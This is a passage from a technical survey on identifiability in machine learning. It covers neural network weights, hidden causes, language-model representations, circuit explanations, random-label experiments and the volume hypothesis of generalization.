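Even when the target is known to be smooth, learning it accurately at every input may take a huge number of samples. Krieg and Ullrich discuss the class of functions on the d-dimensional unit cube whose values and partial derivatives of every order are all at most 1 in size. Always answering zero is off by at most 1 at every input. Guaranteeing any smaller error across all inputs takes at least 2^(d/2) samples when d is even, which is about 10¹⁵ for 100 input variables. Krieg and Ullrich find that assumptions about a function's structure often help more than assumptions about its smoothness.

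Knowing where the inputs lie can also reduce the number of samples needed. Photographs, for example, may occupy only a small part of the space of all possible pixel values. *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis* (2024) considers inputs on a well-behaved surface whose dimension stays fixed as the number of input variables grows. The number of samples then needs to grow only polynomially with the number of variables. The proof uses enough samples to have one close to every point on all but a small fraction of the surface, so a narrow bump in that fraction could still go unnoticed.

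### Exact samples of tanh networks

The bump argument works because a ReLU network can equal zero throughout a region without being zero everywhere. Networks with the activation function tanh, an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1, cannot do this. *Full Rank and Stable Sampling of Tanh Networks* (Grohs and Trödler, 2026) proves that, for a fixed tanh architecture with P weights and almost every choice of 2P + 1 inputs, two networks that agree exactly at those inputs agree everywhere. With five input variables and two hidden layers of 15 units, P is 346, so 693 samples determine the function. For ReLU networks of the same dimensions, the earlier minimum was about 8 × 10¹¹.

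The two results are compatible because the new one requires exact values. Consider a tanh network with one input and two hidden units:

F(x) = tanh(1000(x − 0.49)) − tanh(1000(x − 0.51))

The network has seven weights, so 15 exact samples are enough, and by the theorem, they can all come from between 0.6 and 0.7. Its output is almost exactly 2 at x = 0.5, but never larger than about 10⁻⁷⁸ in that interval. In standard double-precision arithmetic, both tanh terms round to 1 across the interval and all 15 samples come out as zero, so the zero function fits them just as well.

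Grohs and Trödler also prove a guarantee for inexact samples when the weights stay within a closed, bounded set that excludes degenerate cases, such as two units in a layer with identical incoming weights and biases. If each recorded value is within ε of the true value, and the fitted network's output at each sample is within ε of the recorded value, the uniform error is at most 2ε/δ, where δ is a positive number that depends on the set and the samples. But if the set contains both the network above and the same network with its output weights doubled, δ is less than 10⁻⁷⁸ for samples from that interval, so the guarantee is useless at any precision a computer would normally use.

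In earlier work, Grohs and Trödler studied tanh networks whose sampled values are rounded. They proved that, under certain conditions on the architecture, weights and rounding, the root-mean-square error cannot be guaranteed to fall faster than 1/√m, where m is the number of samples. This limit holds up to a value of m that can grow exponentially with the network's depth.

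## Networks that compute the same function by different means

Knowing a network's output at every possible input tells us which function it computes. But different weights may produce the same function, and people may still disagree about the steps by which the network computes it. A similar problem arises when we know the full distribution of some data and want to find the hidden causes behind it. In both cases, extra assumptions can sometimes narrow the possibilities to one.

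### Weights of tanh networks

Reordering the units in a network with one hidden layer of m tanh units does not change the function it computes, and there are m! possible orders. Because tanh(−t) = −tanh(t), reversing the signs of a unit's input weights, bias and output weight does not change the function either. Each unit's signs can be reversed or not, so there are 2ᵐ·m! equivalent settings of the weights and biases. For ten units, that is 1,024 × 3,628,800, or about 3.7 billion.

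In 1992 Héctor Sussmann proved that a tanh network with one hidden layer and no redundant units computes the same function after a change to its weights only if the change reorders hidden units, flips the sign of every weight into and out of a unit, or does both. Fefferman and Markel, in *Recovering a Feed-Forward Net From Its Output*, extended the result to any number of layers. They showed that, under certain conditions, two tanh networks with the same output at every input have the same number of layers, the same number of units in each layer, and the same weights apart from reordering and sign changes.

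The conditions rule out cases where uniqueness plainly fails. If all the weights are zero, the output is constant whatever the architecture. If two units in a layer have the same input weights and bias, only the sum of their output weights matters. Fefferman and Markel therefore require nonzero weights, and nonzero biases whose absolute values differ within each layer. They also exclude certain simple ratios between the weights that leave the same unit. Weights and biases drawn at random from a continuous distribution meet these conditions with probability 1.

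The proof extends the network's output to complex inputs. For a single unit, tanh(wt + b), the output becomes infinite wherever wt + b is an odd multiple of πi/2. With w = 2 and b = 1, these points are π/2 apart on a vertical line in the complex plane that crosses the real axis at −0.5. The spacing equals π/|w|, so |w| must be 2. The line crosses the real axis at −b/w, so the only possible settings are w = 2, b = 1 and the same pair with both signs changed, w = −2, b = −1.

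Near a point where a first-layer unit becomes infinite, the input to a second-layer unit grows without limit, so the second-layer unit becomes infinite at infinitely many points clustered around that point. With another layer, new points cluster around each of these. The number of levels of clustering gives the number of layers, and the spacing within each cluster gives the weights. The condition on ratios prevents two evenly spaced sets of points from combining into a single evenly spaced set, as the odd and even integers do.

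In the previous section, 693 exact samples determined the function of a tanh network with five inputs and two hidden layers of 15 units. If the network meets Fefferman and Markel's conditions, the same samples also narrow its weights to a set of about 1.8 × 10³³ equivalent settings. Rounding can prevent recovery of the weights, as it can for the function.

### Weights of ReLU networks

A continuous family of weight and bias settings gives a ReLU network the same function. Multiplying a hidden unit's input weights and bias by any positive number and dividing its output weights by the same number leaves the function unchanged. Reordering the units within a hidden layer, along with their weights and biases, also leaves it unchanged, but reversing the signs of a unit's weights and bias generally does not.

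The graph of a ReLU network has a crease wherever a unit switches on or off. For a first-layer unit, the crease follows a flat boundary in the input space, and the position of this boundary gives the unit's weights and bias up to a common factor. The creases of deeper units bend where they cross those of earlier units, which helps identify each unit's layer. Rolnick and Kording proved in 2020 that, under certain conditions, this geometry determines all the weights up to reordering and rescaling, as *Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks* (2023) recounts.

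When the conditions fail, other changes to the weights, called hidden symmetries, can also preserve the function. For example, ReLU(x − a) − ReLU(a − x) + a equals x for every number a. Both units bend at a, but their bends cancel, so a cannot be recovered from the output. According to *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026), mathematicians have classified all such cases for one hidden layer and found that they are exceptions. No general description is known for deeper networks.

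*Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) proves that every architecture with at least two inputs and at least two units in each hidden layer has an open set of weight settings that are determined by the function the network computes, up to reordering and rescaling the hidden units. An open set has positive volume, so random weights have some chance of landing in it, but the theorem does not establish how large that chance is. The "most" in the title refers to architectures, not weight settings.

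Near a suitable setting of the weights, the network's function can therefore vary in as many independent directions as there are weights, minus one for each hidden unit. A network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three units and one output has 25 weights and six hidden units, so its function can vary in 19 directions. Moving the weights in the other six directions rescales units without changing the function.

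Removing redundant units does not always remove hidden symmetries. ReLU outputs are never negative, so a second-layer unit with positive weights and a positive bias is on for every input. Raising its bias slightly and lowering the output bias to match leaves the function unchanged. The unit may still be necessary, because it carries signals from the first layer to the output. It stays on when its weights change slightly, so the redundancy persists at nearby weight settings. Grillo and Montúfar prove that an open set of weight settings can have hidden symmetries even though no smaller version of the network computes the same function.

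### Hidden causes

We might explain a photograph by the object it shows, the object's position and the lighting. In independent component analysis (ICA), we try to recover hidden variables like these from observed data, assuming they are statistically independent. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) reviews when such variables can be recovered.

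If the observed values are linear mixtures of independent hidden variables, whether the data can identify those variables depends on their distributions. If s₁ and s₂ are independent and follow the same normal distribution centered on zero, then (s₁ + s₂)/√2 and (s₁ − s₂)/√2 are also independent and follow that distribution, so no amount of data can show which pair is the original. If the hidden variables are not normally distributed, mixing them produces variables that depend on each other, and independent component analysis (ICA) can use this dependence to recover the originals apart from their order, sign and scale.

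This remedy fails when the mixture can be nonlinear. Suppose we have data on children's ages and heights, and we replace each child's height with its percentile among children of the same age. At every age, this percentile is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 100, so it is independent of age. Age and percentile together also determine height, so they qualify as independent hidden variables that generate the data. Height and the child's age percentile among children of the same height qualify too. Georges Darmois described this construction in 1952, and Hyvärinen and Pajunen generalized it in 1999. It works from any starting variable, including arbitrary combinations of age and height, so there are infinitely many solutions.

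Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved a version of this result for machine learning in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. In a disentangled representation, changing a single hidden factor, such as the position of an object in an image, changes a single number. Any set of two or more independent factors with a probability density can be transformed in infinitely many ways into new factors that have the same distribution but each depend on all the old ones. A representation that is disentangled for the old factors is entangled for the new ones, and a learner trained only on the images cannot determine which set produced them. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) stresses that this holds even with infinite data.

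Real images might still have enough structure for a learner with a suitable inductive bias to find the right factors. Locatello and colleagues tested this with more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven data sets with 50 random seeds per setting. The random seed and the training settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method. The researchers also found no reliable way to identify the good models without knowing the true factors. These experiments suggest that the biases of the six methods were not enough to find the right factors reliably, though the theorem does not predict how often a method will succeed on ordinary images.

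Data from several environments can supply the missing information. Suppose age and height-for-age are the true hidden variables, and a second group of children has a different mix of ages but the same pattern of growth. The height-for-age chart from the first group still works in the second, and its percentiles remain independent of age. The age-for-height chart generally does not work, because older children now make up a different share of those at each height. Its percentiles will usually depend on height, which counts against the second explanation.

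In a standard version of the theory, the distribution of each hidden variable changes between environments while the mixing function stays the same. Comparing the log probability of the same observation in two environments cancels a term that depends only on the mixing function. If there are more environments than hidden variables, and the distributions differ enough, the remaining equations determine the variables, apart from their order and a separate transformation of each one. In the simplest models, this transformation can lose information, so we might recover the square of a variable but not its sign.

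An environment can be a place, a period of time or a patient in a medical study, and any recorded variable that changes the distributions suitably can be used in the same way. Time series can also provide the extra constraints without any labels, because independent hidden variables must be independent at every time lag. Another approach is to restrict the mixing function, for instance by letting each hidden variable affect only a few of the observed ones.

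Similar assumptions can help determine which of two variables causes the other. If the variables have a linear relationship and follow bell curves, a model where the first causes the second fits exactly as well as the reverse. Hyvärinen and colleagues explain that other distributions can make the direction identifiable in linear models, and that data from several environments can do so in nonlinear ones.

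### Language-model representations up to a linear map

A language model's predictions determine more about its internal representation than one might expect. In a common design, the network turns the preceding text x into a list of d numbers, f(x). Each token y, meaning a word or part of a word, has its own list, g(y). The probability that y comes next is proportional to exp(f(x)·g(y)), so for any two tokens y and y₀,

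ln p(y|x) − ln p(y₀|x) = f(x)·[g(y) − g(y₀)]

Suppose that d tokens have linearly independent differences g(y) − g(y₀). Then the d linear equations for the d numbers in f(x) have exactly one solution. A second network with the same probabilities has the same left-hand sides but its own f′ and g′. If its differences for these tokens are also independent, eliminating the probabilities gives f(x) = A·f′(x), where A is an invertible matrix that is the same for every text. The probabilities therefore determine the representation up to an invertible linear map. They can't determine it any further, because multiplying every f(x) by an invertible matrix and adjusting every g(y) to compensate never changes the probabilities.

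A linear map keeps parallel directions parallel. If changing a sentence from present to past tense always moves f(x) in one direction, it also does so in every other network of this design that produces the same probabilities, although the direction may be different. Angles and distances can change, and so can the meaning of each number in f(x). If one number represents tense and another represents plurals in the first network, both may represent mixtures of features in the second. *All or None* (2024) studies which linear properties of next-token predictors are identifiable.

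The argument requires the two networks to give exactly the same probabilities. If the token lists nearly lie in fewer than d dimensions, the representations can differ greatly even when the probabilities differ only slightly. The argument also applies only to the final representation, which many different sequences of earlier steps could produce.

### Two ways to search for a mechanism

Méloux and colleagues define an explanation as an algorithm and its location in the network. They describe two strategies for finding a network's mechanism, and both led to many incompatible explanations of the small "exclusive or" network described earlier.

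In the first strategy, "where-then-what", the researcher looks for a circuit whose output matches the whole network's, then interprets each unit in it, here as a logic gate. An interpretation is consistent if translating the units' activations into 0s and 1s and then applying the gates gives the same result as running the network and then translating. The 85 perfect circuits had 45,543 consistent interpretations in total.

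In another network of the same size, one circuit contained a first-layer unit that could be interpreted in two ways. Its activation was above 0.321 when both inputs were 0, below −0.003 when both were 1, and between these values when only one was 1. The unit computes "not both" if activations above −0.003 count as 1, and "neither" if only those above 0.321 do. A second unit in the layer also had both interpretations, with different cutoffs. "Exclusive or" means "not both, and not neither", so either unit could supply either part of this definition.

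The second strategy, "what-then-where", is to start with a candidate algorithm and look for units that could hold its intermediate values. For example, an algorithm could compute P = "A or B" and Q = "not both", then output 1 if P and Q are both 1. To test whether a unit holds P, researchers record its activation on the input (1, 0), then run the network on (0, 0) with that activation copied into the unit. In the algorithm, changing P from 0 to 1 changes the output from 0 to 1, so the network's output should change in the same way if the unit holds P. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such tests in which the network and the algorithm agree.

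In the network with 85 perfect circuits, Méloux and colleagues tried only two algorithms, and both passed every test. They could be placed in the network in 159 ways, not counting placements that were part of a larger one. In the other network, Méloux and colleagues tried all 56 suitable formulas for "exclusive or" with up to three levels of gates, and four had perfect placements. For the algorithm with P and Q, the value P could be in either of two first-layer units.

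The number of explanations grew quickly with network size. As both hidden layers widened from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of placements from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one placement, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. The circuit counts are lower bounds because the search covered only circuits that left out more than 30% of the network.

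Méloux and colleagues trained networks of width three to compute one to six gates at once. The numbers of circuits and interpretations both fell significantly as the number of gates rose from one to four, but did not change significantly from four to six. A network with more tasks may have less spare capacity for alternative circuits. Adding noise to the training inputs reduced the average number of circuits from 52.3 to 28.6 but raised the average number of interpretations from 107,000 to 285,000.

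Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its final layers alone. If the earlier layers contain any valid circuit, it can be joined to each of these, so the whole network has at least 3,209. This shows that ambiguity can persist in a larger network with more realistic data, but it doesn't show how much ambiguity there is in a transformer.

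### Circuits in language models

More recent studies have looked for alternative explanations in real language models by restricting the search. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) began with a demonstration by the company Goodfire, in which Qwen3-32B answered "Scar" to a riddle about *The Lion King*, but "Simba" after researchers removed a group of 18 neurons. Yavuz asked how much of such a group is necessary, using groups of 12 neurons in three smaller models. A group of 12 has only 4,096 subsets, so he could test them all.

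Each question required two steps, such as going from *The Lion King* to Simba and from Simba to Scar. Yavuz copied the 12 neurons' activations from a question about the first step alone into the models' runs on the full question. This made the models prefer the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases, while copying the activations of 12 random neurons never did. A few neurons were often enough. For the *Lion King* question, the smallest sufficient subset had four neurons in one model, seven in another and eight in the third.

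In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the model's preferred answer. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the model was less confident of its original answer, but in only 4 of the 13 where it was more confident. Yavuz chose the confidence threshold after seeing some of the results, so the pattern needs a new test. He also identified these subsets from the scores the model gave the two answers, without checking the text it would then write.

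Circuits that use different parts of a network may still perform the same computation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models' task was to continue a sequence by copying what had followed the same tokens earlier in it. The researchers varied how common the tokens were and repeated each extraction three times. The circuits for rare and common tokens had different connections, but connections found with one kind of token also helped with the others. A core shared by most of the circuits achieved at least 99% of their performance in every model except the smallest.

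Bayat Makou and colleagues also trained small transformers to follow two rules that relied on different components. Their method detected the difference, so it could find distinct mechanisms in at least some cases. They conclude that the discovery algorithm picks one of many interchangeable circuits each time it runs. Méloux and colleagues would still count two such circuits as different explanations, but someone interested only in the algorithm the circuits carry out could treat them as the same explanation.

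*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports that circuits found through different but defensible choices of analysis do not function interchangeably. This is compatible with the finding of Bayat Makou and colleagues, because they changed the inputs and kept the method fixed.

The level of detail also affects how stable and task-specific a circuit is. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) studied five language models and found that circuits made of large components were similar across examples of a task, but were also largely the same for different tasks. Circuits made of individual neurons were specific to a task but varied between examples.

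### When any algorithm fits any network

The what-then-where strategy depends on how freely the researcher can translate a network's activations into an algorithm's variables. This translation is called an alignment map. The simplest kind assigns each variable its own neurons. Most current work allows linear maps, in which a variable can correspond to a direction across many neurons. Causal abstraction, the general theory behind the method, also permits nonlinear maps.

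Sutter, Minder and colleagues proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) that if the map between a network's activations and an algorithm's variables is unrestricted, every algorithm for a task fits every network that performs the task, under a few further assumptions. The main one is that different inputs always produce different activations in each layer. The activations then identify the input, so a sufficiently complicated map can compute the value of any of the algorithm's variables from them. Another assumption is that, for each possible output, every layer has some activations that produce it. After an intervention, the map can therefore supply activations that give the output the algorithm requires. The network then passes the test because the map carries out the algorithm's computation.

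The theorem guarantees only that such a map exists, so Sutter and colleagues tested whether training could find one. One task was to predict who receives something. If Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it away, the next name should be Juana. The candidate algorithm had one intermediate variable, the order of the names. With a nonlinear map, the algorithm matched Pythia models with random weights in 100% of interchange tests, although these models could not do the task. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model.

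The nonlinear maps sometimes failed. In one task, one of the three candidate algorithms stayed near 50% accuracy with every kind of map, which Sutter and colleagues attribute to the limited size of their maps. In another task, accuracy was low when the test names differed from those used to train the map, which suggests that the map had memorized facts about particular names. Testing on new kinds of input can therefore expose some false matches, although the theorem rules out a guarantee based on interchange tests alone.

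Restricting the maps to linear ones avoids the theorem, but the restriction needs justification. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that linearity is plausible if later parts of a network can easily read linear information. It reports no known pretrained large language model in which a nonlinear representation realizes a causal variable, but researchers who look only for linear representations are unlikely to find other kinds. Small networks trained to repeat sequences use nonlinear representations, so a search limited to linear maps could miss a real mechanism.

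One could also require each variable to have its own place in the network. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that a network and an algorithm can agree under every matching intervention even if the variables lack separate places. It therefore uses a stricter definition, in which each concept corresponds to a separate block of learned coordinates. This excludes some explanations but does not by itself guarantee a single one. In the experiments of Méloux and colleagues, variables also had separate locations, but many placements remained.

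### Whether an explanation has to be unique

An explanation can be useful without being the only one. Méloux and colleagues discuss the pragmatic view that an explanation need only predict what a network will do and help people control it. Classical mechanics provides a precedent. Its Lagrangian and Hamiltonian forms describe different underlying quantities but make the same predictions, and physicists use whichever is more convenient.

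Interpretability researchers have used the same argument. Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues warned that an intervention can activate a dormant pathway, which the network does not normally use, and so give a false picture of the network's mechanism. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied, among other things, that the resulting explanation still allowed people to predict and change the network's behavior. The objection is much weaker if predicting and changing behavior are the only goals.

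But an explanation that correctly predicts the effect of one intervention can be wrong about another. In a separate experiment, Yavuz found 12 neurons that seemed important when a model answered questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, and the effect carried over to new questions. Replacing their activations with those from questions about other cities changed almost nothing, because the neurons provided a nearly constant signal that the model needed for every question. The explanation that the neurons contained the answer would also have predicted the effect of setting them to zero, but not the effect of the replacement.

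The pragmatic goal of removing a behavior also requires knowledge of more than one circuit. One circuit that can produce the behavior is enough to explain how it could arise, but disabling that circuit may not stop it. Earlier work that Yavuz cites found backup components in a language model that take over when researchers disable the main ones.

Méloux and colleagues found that choosing the smallest circuit still left more than one explanation, and they question whether one extra unit is a good reason to reject a completely different account. They suggest stricter tests, such as requiring an explanation to account for every state of the network and requiring evidence that the parts it leaves out have no effect. These tests could reduce the number of explanations, but they may also reject simplified ones that work well in practice.

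How much uniqueness matters therefore depends on the claim. Someone who uses a circuit to steer a model can test whether the steering works on the inputs of interest. But telling a regulator that a model reaches its decisions in a particular way is a claim about the mechanism, and a successful prediction does not support that claim over an incompatible one that predicts the same result.

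## Experiments that measure how common each kind of fit is

The existence argument shows that a flexible network can fit its training data and still be wrong about other inputs, but not how much of weight space these bad fits fill or how often training reaches one. Both questions need experiments. In the best-known early experiment, researchers trained networks on random labels.

### Random labels

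In 2016 Zhang and colleagues trained image classifiers on real labels and, separately, on random ones, using the same architecture, training method and settings. For the random labels, they assigned each of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images one of the ten classes at random, so nothing in an image helped to predict its label.

Their network, with 1,649,402 weights, classified every training image correctly whether the labels were real or random. On test images it scored 85.75% after training on the real labels and 9.78% after training on the random ones, which is about the same as guessing. Random labels made training only slightly slower. Networks of the same kind could also fit images made of pure noise. On ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million training images in 1,000 classes, a larger network fitted 95.2% of random labels, although the researchers had not adjusted the training settings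 for the task.

Capacity alone cannot explain the success on real labels. A standard capacity bound limits the gap between training and test error using only the function class and the number of examples, which were the same in both runs. Since the gap was about 90 percentage points for random labels, a valid bound must allow a gap that large for real labels too, where it was only 14 points. Uniform stability, a measure of how much a learner's answer can change when one example is replaced, has the same problem because it also ignores the labels.

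Regularizers, which discourage overfitting during training, do not fully explain why neural networks do well on test data. On ImageNet, removing all of them lowered test accuracy from 77.84% to 59.80%, still far above the 0.1% expected from guessing. When Zhang and colleagues randomized only some of the CIFAR-10 labels, the networks fitted both the wrong labels and the right ones. Test error rose gradually with the share of wrong labels, so the networks kept some of what they had learned from the correct examples.

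### The smallest weights that fit

In linear regression with more features than examples, we can work out exactly which fit gradient descent finds. Suppose the only example has feature values 1 and 2 and output 5. A linear model with two weights fits it whenever w₁ + 2w₂ = 5, so (5, 0), (3, 1), (1, 2) and infinitely many other pairs of weights work.

Gradient descent on the squared error changes the weights by a multiple of the example's features, here (1, 2), so weights that start at zero stay on the line through (0, 0) and (1, 2). With a step size of 0.1, they go to (0.5, 1), then (0.75, 1.5), then (0.875, 1.75), and they approach (1, 2). This is the minimum-norm solution, the fit whose squared weights have the smallest sum. The sum is 5 for (1, 2), 10 for (3, 1) and 25 for (5, 0).

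The preference for small weights comes from the starting point and the direction of the steps, not from the data or the error formula. If the weights start at (2, −1) instead, gradient descent ends at (3, 1), because the steps never change the part of the weights perpendicular to (1, 2). The preference can also produce wrong predictions. If the true output is five times the first feature, the correct weights are (5, 0), and the minimum-norm solution gives 1 instead of 5 for the input (1, 0).

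With more examples, gradient descent starting from zero reaches weights that are a combination of the training inputs. If those inputs are linearly independent, only one such combination fits the data. Zhang and colleagues computed solutions of this kind for CIFAR-10. An exact fit based on a standard measure of similarity between raw pixel values had a test error of 46%. When they first passed the images through a network with random, untrained filters, the error fell to 17%. They used the same rule to choose among exact fits in both cases, so the improvement came from the features.

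### Benign interpolation and double descent

Benign interpolation means fitting the training data exactly and still predicting new data well. Sterkenburg and colleagues note that this conflicts with the older statistical intuition that a perfect fit is a sign of overfitting. It also occurs outside neural networks. Wilson reproduces it with a polynomial of degree 150 and a penalty that grows with the degree of each term. The polynomial can fit pure noise perfectly, but when the data lie on a straight line, the penalty leads it to use only the first two terms.

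Double descent is a related pattern in test error as models get larger. The error first falls, then rises as the model approaches the size at which it can just fit the training data, and then falls again. Wilson shows this for a deep network and for a linear model with random features.

Extra features can make a fit less sensitive to noise. Suppose a single training example has one feature, with value 0.1, and output 1. The only weight that fits is 10, and an error of 0.1 in the recorded output would shift it by 1. If we add a second feature with value 1, infinitely many pairs of weights fit the example. The pair with the smallest norm is about 0.1 and 0.99, and the same recording error would shift it by a distance of only about 0.1. A larger set of candidates can therefore come with better predictions if the learner's bias, here toward small norms, suits the problem.

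### The volume hypothesis

In the linear example, the training method selects the fit. Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, proposed that networks can predict well without such selection. Their volume hypothesis is that weight settings that fit the training data and predict well fill a much larger volume than those that fit it but predict badly. If so, almost any method that finds a fit would find one that predicts well.

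Chiang and colleagues tested this with a method they called guess and check. It draws every weight at random between −1 and 1, keeps the network if it classifies all the training examples correctly, and otherwise starts again. Because the method is equally likely to draw any of the fits, the average accuracy of the networks it keeps estimates the average over the whole volume of fits. They used LeNet, a small image classifier with more than 10,000 weights, to separate two classes of image given between 2 and 32 training examples. Bad fits existed, because the same network could classify all the training examples correctly and 10,000 test images wrongly. Guess and check nevertheless reached a test accuracy comparable to that of stochastic gradient descent.

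The researchers grouped the networks by training loss, after rescaling the weights so that their size alone could not reduce the loss, and compared accuracy only within each group. In the slides for a talk on the work, *Loss landscape is all you need*, Chiang acknowledged that gradient descent would do much better without this grouping, because most guess-and-check networks have a higher loss. But the volume hypothesis is about the typical fit, which is one of these higher-loss networks.

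Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, pointed out that Chiang and colleagues had also started gradient descent from unusually large weights, between −1 and 1. Large weights produce large outputs, so the loss becomes tiny as soon as the training examples are on the right side of the boundary. The gradient is then almost zero and training effectively stops, with the boundary still close to some examples.

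Peleg and Hein collected 2,000 LeNets for each method, all of which fitted the same 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. With the large starting weights, average accuracy on test images was 83.6% for gradient descent and 82.8% for guess and check. With standard starting weights, gradient descent reached 96.3%, while the accuracy of guess and check did not change, because rescaling a layer of this network does not affect which class it chooses. Gradient descent also improved almost all of the networks that guess and check had found when it started from them. The researchers concluded that the fits with the best predictions occupy only a small part of the volume.

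The architecture still plays an important role. If we chose a labeling of the images at random from all those that match the 16 examples, we would expect it to be right on 50% of the remaining images. A LeNet with random weights that fits the same examples gets 82.8% of them right, without using gradient descent.

Wider networks improved the results of gradient descent but barely changed those of guess and check, so Peleg and Hein attribute the benefit of width to training. Extra layers made guess and check worse and did not help gradient descent, which suggests that the effect of depth comes from the architecture. However, all these experiments used at most 32 training examples. Random guesses would get 32 two-way labels all correct about once in four billion tries. Random networks can do better than that, but the number of networks that guess and check must try still rises exponentially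 with the number of examples.

### Estimating volume without guessing

Physicists face a similar problem when they count the arrangements of a material that have a given energy, since some energies are too rare to find by chance. *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (Ge Zhang, 2022) applied one of the physicists' methods to a small network that had to separate points on a spiral. Among the weight settings with zero training error, the largest share by volume had very high test accuracy.

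Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks’ Generalizability*, extended this approach to four tasks. They used molecular simulation techniques to estimate the volume of weight settings at each combination of training loss and test performance. The "entropy" in the title is the logarithm of that volume. At low training loss, networks from the largest volumes generally performed better on test data than those that gradient descent found, which supports the volume hypothesis. The version published in 2026 adds that the advantage was greater in narrower networks, and that it disappeared in one task when the network was wide enough.

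Networks that predict equally well can differ in other ways. *The Grokked Illusion* (2026) compares high-entropy networks with networks trained by AdamW, a common variant of gradient descent, after both had learned modular arithmetic. When the networks then memorized some new, noisy examples, the high-entropy networks kept about 95% accuracy on the original task, while the AdamW networks fell to about 75%.

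*Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) suggests that Peleg and Hein may have reached the opposite conclusion to Yang and colleagues because they used very few examples, while Yang and colleagues used more. To test this, Pakman and colleagues used training sets of 30, 300 and 600 images in ten classes.

They made the counting easier by allowing each weight only two values, 1 and −1. Their base network has 75,958 weights, which gives 2⁷⁵⁹⁵⁸ possible networks, or about 10²²⁸⁶⁵. They divided these into cells, each containing the networks with a particular training accuracy and a narrow range of test accuracy, and estimated the relative sizes of the cells with the Wang–Landau algorithm. The algorithm starts from any network in the chosen range and gives every cell the same estimated size. It then repeats these steps:

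1. Flip a few randomly chosen weights, usually between three and nine, and measure the new network's training and test accuracy.
2. Divide the estimated size of the current cell by that of the new network's cell. If the result is 1 or more, move to the new network. Otherwise, move with a probability equal to the result.
3. Multiply the estimated size of the cell that now contains the network by a factor f, which starts at about 2.718, and record a visit to that cell.
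4. When all the cells have had a similar number of visits, replace f with its square root and start counting visits again.

The process stops when f is almost exactly 1. The method works because each visit to a cell raises that cell's estimated size, which makes further moves into it less likely. If one cell contains 1,000 times as many networks as another, the walk at first visits the larger cell much more often. The visits even out only when the larger cell's estimate is about 1,000 times the smaller's, which is the correct ratio. Pakman and colleagues ran several walks at once on overlapping ranges of accuracy and let them exchange networks. The longest run took 645 hours, with almost a billion steps per walk.

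A network picked at random from those that fit all the training images would almost certainly have a test accuracy close to the most common one, because the number of such networks falls very quickly on either side of it. The table compares this typical accuracy with the average for gradient descent, using the base network on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing).

| Training images | MNIST, typical exact fit | MNIST, gradient descent | Fashion-MNIST, typical exact fit | Fashion-MNIST, gradient descent |
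|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 31.7% | 58.8% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 62.1% | 76.5% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 67.3% | 76.4% |

On MNIST, the advantage of gradient descent fell from 30.2 percentage points to 13.5. Pakman and colleagues conclude that gradient descent's bias toward particular fits matters most when data are scarce, and that the architecture matters more as the amount of data grows.

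From 30 to 300 images, the gap shrank for all three architectures on both data sets. The trend from 300 to 600 is less clear. In a deeper network on MNIST, the gap widened from 8.3 points to 12.6. With stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights after small batches of images, the gap widened slightly in three of the six cases, though by much less than the variation between training runs.

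Whether the gap grows with more data also depends on how we measure it. With 30 MNIST images, the typical fit made 1.7 times as many test errors as gradient descent, and with 600 it made 2.2 times as many, so by this measure the advantage of gradient descent grew. On Fashion-MNIST the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4, partly because gradient descent did not improve between 300 and 600 images. We can't tell from these results whether the gap would disappear with much more data.

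### What the narrowing curves show

Pakman and colleagues also plotted the number of exact fits at each level of test accuracy. For every architecture and data set, the peak of this curve became sharper as they added training images. The typical fit therefore became more accurate, and fits with an unusually high or low accuracy made up a smaller share of the total.

Even a tiny share of the networks that fit the training data can include a huge number of networks. If fitting 600 labels in ten classes were as unlikely as guessing them all correctly at random, one network in 10⁶⁰⁰ would fit, leaving about 10²²²²⁶⁵ exact fits. If only one in 10¹⁰⁰ of those fits had a given accuracy, about 10²²²¹⁶⁵ networks would still have it. For the base network on MNIST, gradient descent reached an accuracy outside the range that the researchers measured, so we do not know how rare networks with that accuracy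 are.

A sharper peak shows that the candidates' accuracies are becoming more similar, but their answers could still differ. Two networks that each classify 75% of the test images correctly disagree on half of the test set if they have no mistakes in common.

Binary weights made these estimates possible, but ordinary networks have continuous ones. Gradient descent cannot adjust binary weights directly, so the experiment used a special training method, which may have a different bias from ordinary training. The largest training set had 600 images, while the full MNIST training set has 60,000. Pakman and colleagues say they did not aim to model large-scale training. The experiment does not show how a typical exact fit would compare with a trained network at the sizes people use in practice.

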